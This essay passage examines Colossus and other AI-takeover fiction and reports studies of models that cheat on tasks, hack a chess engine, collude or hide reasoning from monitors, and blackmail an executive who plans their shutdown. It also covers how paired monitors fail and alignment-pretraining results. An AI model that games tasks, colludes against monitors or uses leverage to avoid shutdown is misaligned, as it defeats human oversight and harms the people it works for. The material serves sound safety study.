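Other models have ignored clear wording. MIRI reproduces figures from the evaluation group METR on a task where a model cheated 80% of the time. When the instructions asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time. The instruction described almost exactly what Loosemore expected a clever machine to do without being told. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that warnings cut cheating by 22 models on hacking tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%.

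More capable models do not always cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, which fits Loosemore's view that intelligence makes machines less literal. But *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with the opposite result. The research group Palisade told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, while its successor o3 hacked it in 88% and never won fairly. Training explains both results better than intelligence does. Training that rewards winning by any means can make a cleverer model cheat more, and developers who notice the problem can train against it.

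Pressure may also matter. Palisade's models faced a game they could not win honestly, and GPT-5.2 in Payne's war games was restrained until it had a deadline. A ruling computer would face its hardest choices under similar pressure, when a war was about to start or its own control was in doubt, and its good behaviour on easy tasks would be a poor guide to what it would do then.

Ordinary users seem to complain more about AI agents doing too much than about reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as "overeagerness", which suggests going beyond what anyone asked for, and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may notice overreach more easily than quiet cheating. Colossus also goes beyond its instructions when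 it is told to guard a country and takes charge of the world.

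## How the stories are cited in arguments about AI takeover

People who cite *Colossus* in arguments about AI usually do so for a single plot point, such as the missing off switch or the alliance between two rival machines. They mostly mean the film, and they often get another part of it wrong. The historian Paul Edwards treated it in 1996 as a product of Cold War culture, but later writers have more often drawn lessons about machines from it.

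### From comic advice to a catalogue of failures

In October 2007, David Pynadath, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, gave mock advice to designers of evil computers in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, holding up Colossus as their role model. His first tip concerns effectors, the parts of a robot or program that act on the world. Colossus had the world's nuclear weapons as effectors, and Pynadath wrote that it could have done just as well by following a single rule to bomb anyone who refused its demands.

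This is a fair point about where the machine's power comes from, but it is overstated. A device with only that rule would not have detected crews fitting fake triggers to its warheads, and it would have been threatening people with weapons that didn't work.

Pynadath's better observation is that a computer's funders affect whether people can shut it down. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comes from a space programme, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions. Colossus comes from a military programme that feared Soviet saboteurs, so its builders kept everybody out. Pynadath advised the aspiring villain to find sponsors who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself". The joke explains how sensible officials could leave out an off switch, since a builder who worries only about enemies will see human access as a weakness. Pynadath wrote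 that the Colossus film opened one year after *2001*, but it opened two years after, and his quotations from the broadcast speech are paraphrases.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, put the film to a more formal use. They sorted AI failures by the harm done, by how far people had intended the failure, by how hard it would be to prevent, and by the stage of a system's life at which the fault enters. Most of their cases are real, from industrial accidents to biased hiring software. A short section on hypothetical failures treats the *Terminator* films, in which a machine tries to destroy humanity, as typical of most screen fiction about AI failure, and lists *Colossus* as a variation in which "the AI imprisons humanity to end conflict". Each story has a string of codes, with these meanings:

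| | *The Terminator* | *Colossus* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | Physical, emotional, financial | Mental, emotional |
| Harm to companies | Financial | None |
| Harm to communities | Financial, social, cultural | Social, cultural |
| Human intention | Negligent and intentional | Negligent and intentional |
| Preventable | With great difficulty | With great difficulty |
| Stage | Concept and operation | Concept and operation |

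The *Colossus* column leaves out physical harm, which Scott and Yampolskiy define as anything from inconvenience to loss of life. The machine in the film lets a missile destroy a town, orders executions and sets off two warheads. "Imprisons" suits Forbin's life under the cameras but overstates what happens to most of humanity. Scott and Yampolskiy also give Colossus the same goal as the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", but the description fits those robots better because they smother people with care instead of using missiles.

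Scott and Yampolskiy code the failure in *Colossus* as both negligent, meaning that people could have foreseen it but didn't, and intentional, meaning that it was deliberate but not malicious. Together these codes put much of the blame on the builders, and the code "concept" places part of the mistake in the decision to build the machine at all. That makes the rating "preventable with great difficulty" a little odd, since a government can avoid a bad concept by not going ahead. Scott and Yampolskiy rate China's online censorship, which they also fault at the concept stage, as trivially preventable. Their rating for *Colossus* makes more sense if an arms race would have pushed one government or the other into building it anyway. They warn that such ratings are partly subjective.

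In the same year, Noessel recommended the film over *The Terminator* in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* as an introduction to conflict between people and machines, because the film gives its machine a reason for killing. He also wrote that the film leaves millions dead, although the machine speaks of thousands.

After ChatGPT appeared, journalists returned to *Colossus* as a prophecy. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023), published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, compares the speed of Colossus's printed answers to that of a chatbot. Savino summarises the plot fairly well and sees that the machines' goal is not evil although their methods are. But he takes Colossus's announcement that another machine exists as a sign of self-awareness, when a radar set can detect another radar set without being aware of anything. He also states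 as fact, without evidence, that many computer programs are already self-aware. He ends by naming emotion and a soul as humanity's two advantages over such a machine, but Forbin has both and still loses to Colossus in the novel.

In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips for training AI models. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* pointed out that the name matches the film's and speculated that Musk might not have known about the film, might have wanted a word for something enormous, or might have intended the reference. The article cites no statement from Musk or xAI, and the link remains undocumented. The name could also have come from the Colossus computer that British codebreakers used during the Second World War. Peddie, in *xAI supercomputer lights up*, wrote that reality had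 taken almost 60 years to catch up with science fiction. But apart from the name, a computer that trains chatbots has little in common with one that commands missiles.

Writers on AI risk seem hardly ever to cite *Vulcan's Hammer*, and those who want a story by Philip K. Dick choose others. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of the idea that machines might evolve, discusses "Second Variety" (1953) as early science fiction's most explicit treatment of machines that reproduce and evolve. It also discusses "Autofac" (1955), which ends with the seeds of self-copying factories being launched into space. *Vulcan's Hammer* is probably neglected because critics rank it low and it never had a famous film. It would suit some current arguments better than *Colossus* does, because it depicts officials controlling what an AI learns and an AI secretly working to destroy its successor.

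The best-known arguments about AI takeover make little use of either story. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, relies mainly on its own hypothetical machines, such as one that makes paperclips. In nuclear policy, *Dr. Strangelove* is the more familiar reference. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he and a colleague left the cinema agreeing that the film was essentially a documentary.

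### Two rival machines that cooperate

AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI risk, posted an article on the forum LessWrong about stories that illustrate misalignment, from King Midas and the golem to HAL and Skynet. A reader proposed adding *Colossus*. When somebody asked what it would illustrate that the article didn't already cover, the reader suggested "collusion between AIs", which other takeover stories mostly lack.

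The exchange produced a draft paragraph for the article. The draft attributes the takeover to instrumental convergence. In its account, two AIs discuss their shared control of their creators' nuclear weapons and decide to take over. They talk so fast, and about such difficult ideas, that nobody can see the conspiracy forming.

The draft is right about the alliance but adds details that the film doesn't give. Once the computers switch to their own language, nobody on either side can read what they say, so the audience never learns when or why they decided to take over. The two leaders also notice the conversation and are worried enough to cut the link, and the computers respond by launching missiles.

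Collusion matters because some plans for controlling AI use one system to watch another. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of those actions. If the second monitor approves whatever the first approves, the pair misses 10%, so the second adds no protection. If both cooperate with the system they are watching, they may report nothing.

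The governments in *Colossus* have a crude version of this protection without planning it, because each side's machine has an armed rival that could deter it if it went wrong. That safeguard disappears once the machines cooperate. People make cooperation easy by linking the machines and leaving the link open for hours after anyone can understand the messages. A rule that the computers could exchange only messages that people understood would have given Forbin a better chance of seeing the takeover coming.

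Developers today have a related problem with single systems. They often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unwritten reasoning leaves overseers in much the same position as Forbin with a printout he can't follow, though it is not a conspiracy. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

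The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during the July 2026 test provide some real evidence of AI agents cooperating against their instructions. But those agents came from one company and were taking the same test. Colossus and Guardian come from enemy countries, so their alliance is more surprising and more like the secret bargain behind Consensus-1 in AI 2027.

### Whether a story can count as evidence

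In the same month as Pynadath's joke, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the serious use of films in "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007). He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people often answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated the films rather like historical cases, though they didn't believe they were prophecies, and began by asking whether the future would resemble them, so the discussion started from a screenwriter's scenario.

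Yudkowsky objected that a novelist has to pick one outcome and make its details definite, choosing them because they make a good story. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance about most of the details.

Details make a story more vivid but less probable. If a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening. A reader who judges the story by how convincing each scene feels will badly overestimate its probability.

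The existence of a story also proves little, because evidence for a claim must be more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Jones's readers feared nuclear war and were curious about computers, so he could have written and sold *Colossus* whether or not real computers were ever going to be dangerous. The novel therefore barely changes the probability of an AI takeover.

Stories can still be useful in an argument. In *Colossus*, people do all the physical work for the computer because they are under threat. This answers the objection that a computer could never take over because it has no body, but it doesn't make a takeover more likely. AISafety.info similarly recommends treating such comparisons as "illustrations rather than arguments". It adds that some very dangerous failures would make dull films, so fiction covers them less.

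Even a story used only as an illustration needs checking, because its author can make implausible things happen. The film is plausible when Forbin's staff install the cameras, since people do carry out orders when somebody threatens a city. But the machine produces a new statement of gravitation after a few hours of study because a screenwriter wanted it to, and a reader who accepts this has assumed the abilities that make the machine hard to stop.

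In June 1983 President Reagan made good use of a film by taking a question from it and looking elsewhere for the answer. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), he watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and then asked General John Vessey whether anything like it could happen. Vessey investigated and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The following year Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film was useful partly because the screenwriters had asked Willis Ware, a computer security expert, whether the plot was plausible.

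According to AISafety.info, some people who worry about AI, including the journalist Matt Yglesias, defend even *The Terminator* as a comparison for AI risk. The site adds that many in the field dislike the comparison because audiences remember Skynet as malicious and picture killer androids. *Colossus* is less open to these objections because its machine has no robots and gives a reason for what it does.

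Other critics think fiction has distorted the whole subject. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) argues that a "Frankenstein Syndrome" warps the debate and that people use stories to prove that superintelligence is possible and probably imminent. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes expectations about AI as fundamentally shaped by fiction, and counts an armed machine that sets its own goals among the exaggerated dangers.

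The criticism works against anyone who offers *Colossus* as proof, but it is much weaker against the fear itself, since people can get a true belief from an unreliable source. Steve Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off doesn't mention a film and would be no better or worse if nobody had ever written about a rebellious computer. The agents that cheated and broke out of test environments in 2026 are evidence of a kind neither work had to address.

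### Research on AI narratives

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who have studied how people imagine intelligent machines, looked for patterns in about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. In "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality" (2019), they sorted what they found into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of what makes a person human
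- freedom from work, and becoming redundant
- machines that satisfy every desire, and people who no longer need each other
- power over others, and an uprising by the machines

Control separates the hope from the fear in each pair. *Colossus* moves from the hope to the fear in the fourth pair. The President wants a machine that will protect his country from its enemies, and the machine uses the same missiles to rule him. *Vulcan's Hammer* fits less neatly because the nations in Dick's novel give one computer power over all of them in order to end domination.

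Cave and Dihal argued that such expectations, even when they have little to do with the technology, can affect how governments regulate AI and how companies build it. For "Scary Robots" (2019), they and Kate Coughlan surveyed a representative sample of the British public about eight common narratives, based on the four hopes and the four fears. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the participants thought AI meant robots, and many felt they had no influence over how it developed.

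The survey measured how people react to these ideas, not where they got them, so it can't show that films caused the concern. People who had never seen a film about AI might also dislike the thought of a machine taking over. The confusion with robots does suggest a practical use for *Colossus*. People who picture AI as a metal body may look for danger in the wrong place, and the film shows danger coming from a computer's control of weapons and communications.

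### Models that learn from takeover stories

Language models are trained on text that includes stories about AI. In a March 2025 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner warned of *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model behaves badly partly because it learned from its training text to predict that AIs behave badly.

To imitate text well, a language model has to learn how different kinds of characters behave, including AI characters. In situations that its later training as a helpful assistant doesn't cover, it may do what the text it learned from suggests an AI would do. Anthropic's *persona selection model* gives HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of the "concerning baggage" that comes with being an AI, and suggests that developers create better role models and train AIs to resemble them.

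Anthropic tested AI models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the AI down and company email revealed that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did this. They considered whether part of its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no examples of an AI using tools by itself. Claude apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it.

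One piece of evidence for this is that the model behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers thought the model had "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. They didn't test this directly by training a model without the science fiction and comparing the two. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), omits the uncertainty. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also quotes Anthropic blaming "internet text" that portrays AI as evil, which is a broader category than fiction.

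Kutasov and colleagues tested a remedy based on fiction. They had a model write stories about AIs that behaved in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. None of the stories was designed around blackmail or the other test scenarios. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration explained what the AI was thinking and why it acted. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitution documents also persisted after later reinforcement learning.

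Other methods worked at least as well as the stories. Training a model on thousands of examples in which an AI declined a similar temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also showed good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised a person with an ethical problem had the same effect with about a twenty-eighth of the text. So explaining why an action is right may matter more than putting the explanation in a story. Kutasov and colleagues were unsure which features of the stories helped, and did not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

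In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of controlled experiment that the blackmail study lacked. They trained several language models almost from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each, and varied only what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents in which AIs behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

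The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI survive, gain power or deceive people. They based some of the questions on articles about AI safety, including AI 2027, and wrote the artificial documents to match those. Other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The last column gives the results on the article questions after standard training as a helpful assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

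| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI has some effect on models, since removing it made them choose the bad action less often. But the filter removed news and technical discussion along with fiction, so these results don't show how much the stories contributed.

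The third row is harder to explain. The extra documents about bad AIs had only a small effect at first, and after assistant training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end, the harm was larger and lasted. The timing of a takeover story in training may therefore matter as much as its content.

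Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents show an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it, and a model that has never seen such choices may have little to guide it. Taken at face value, these results give developers more reason to commission better material than to remove every hostile AI like HAL from their data. The added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points.

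These results come from small models answering two-option questions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition. A model that picks the cooperative answer in a quiz might still act differently when given real tools and a real goal. A model can also have learned a story without copying the machine in it. In Sermanet and colleagues' test, Gemini disagreed with many fictional machines.

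The two studies seem to disagree about fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried long stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion, but these helped far less than their short documents. They thought that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that such small models could not apply a lesson from an adventure story to a dispute about shutting down an AI. Anthropic's stories explained the AI's reasoning, and its models were larger. Either difference might explain the better result, but no experiment has tested them separately.

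None of these studies isolated the effect of any one story, so they give no evidence that *Colossus* has changed a model's behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Stories about superhuman machines like Colossus tend to end in conquest, while most stories about helpful chatbots are mild, so a model that thought of itself as superhuman would have worse examples to follow.

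Good stories may not be enough to counter this. In December 2026, seven months after the blackmail study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had chosen their methods because the effects carried over to situations unlike the training examples, and by their account every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards had improved. But they could test only for kinds of misbehaviour they had thought of, and nobody has yet been able to test a model that actually controlled a country's weapons.
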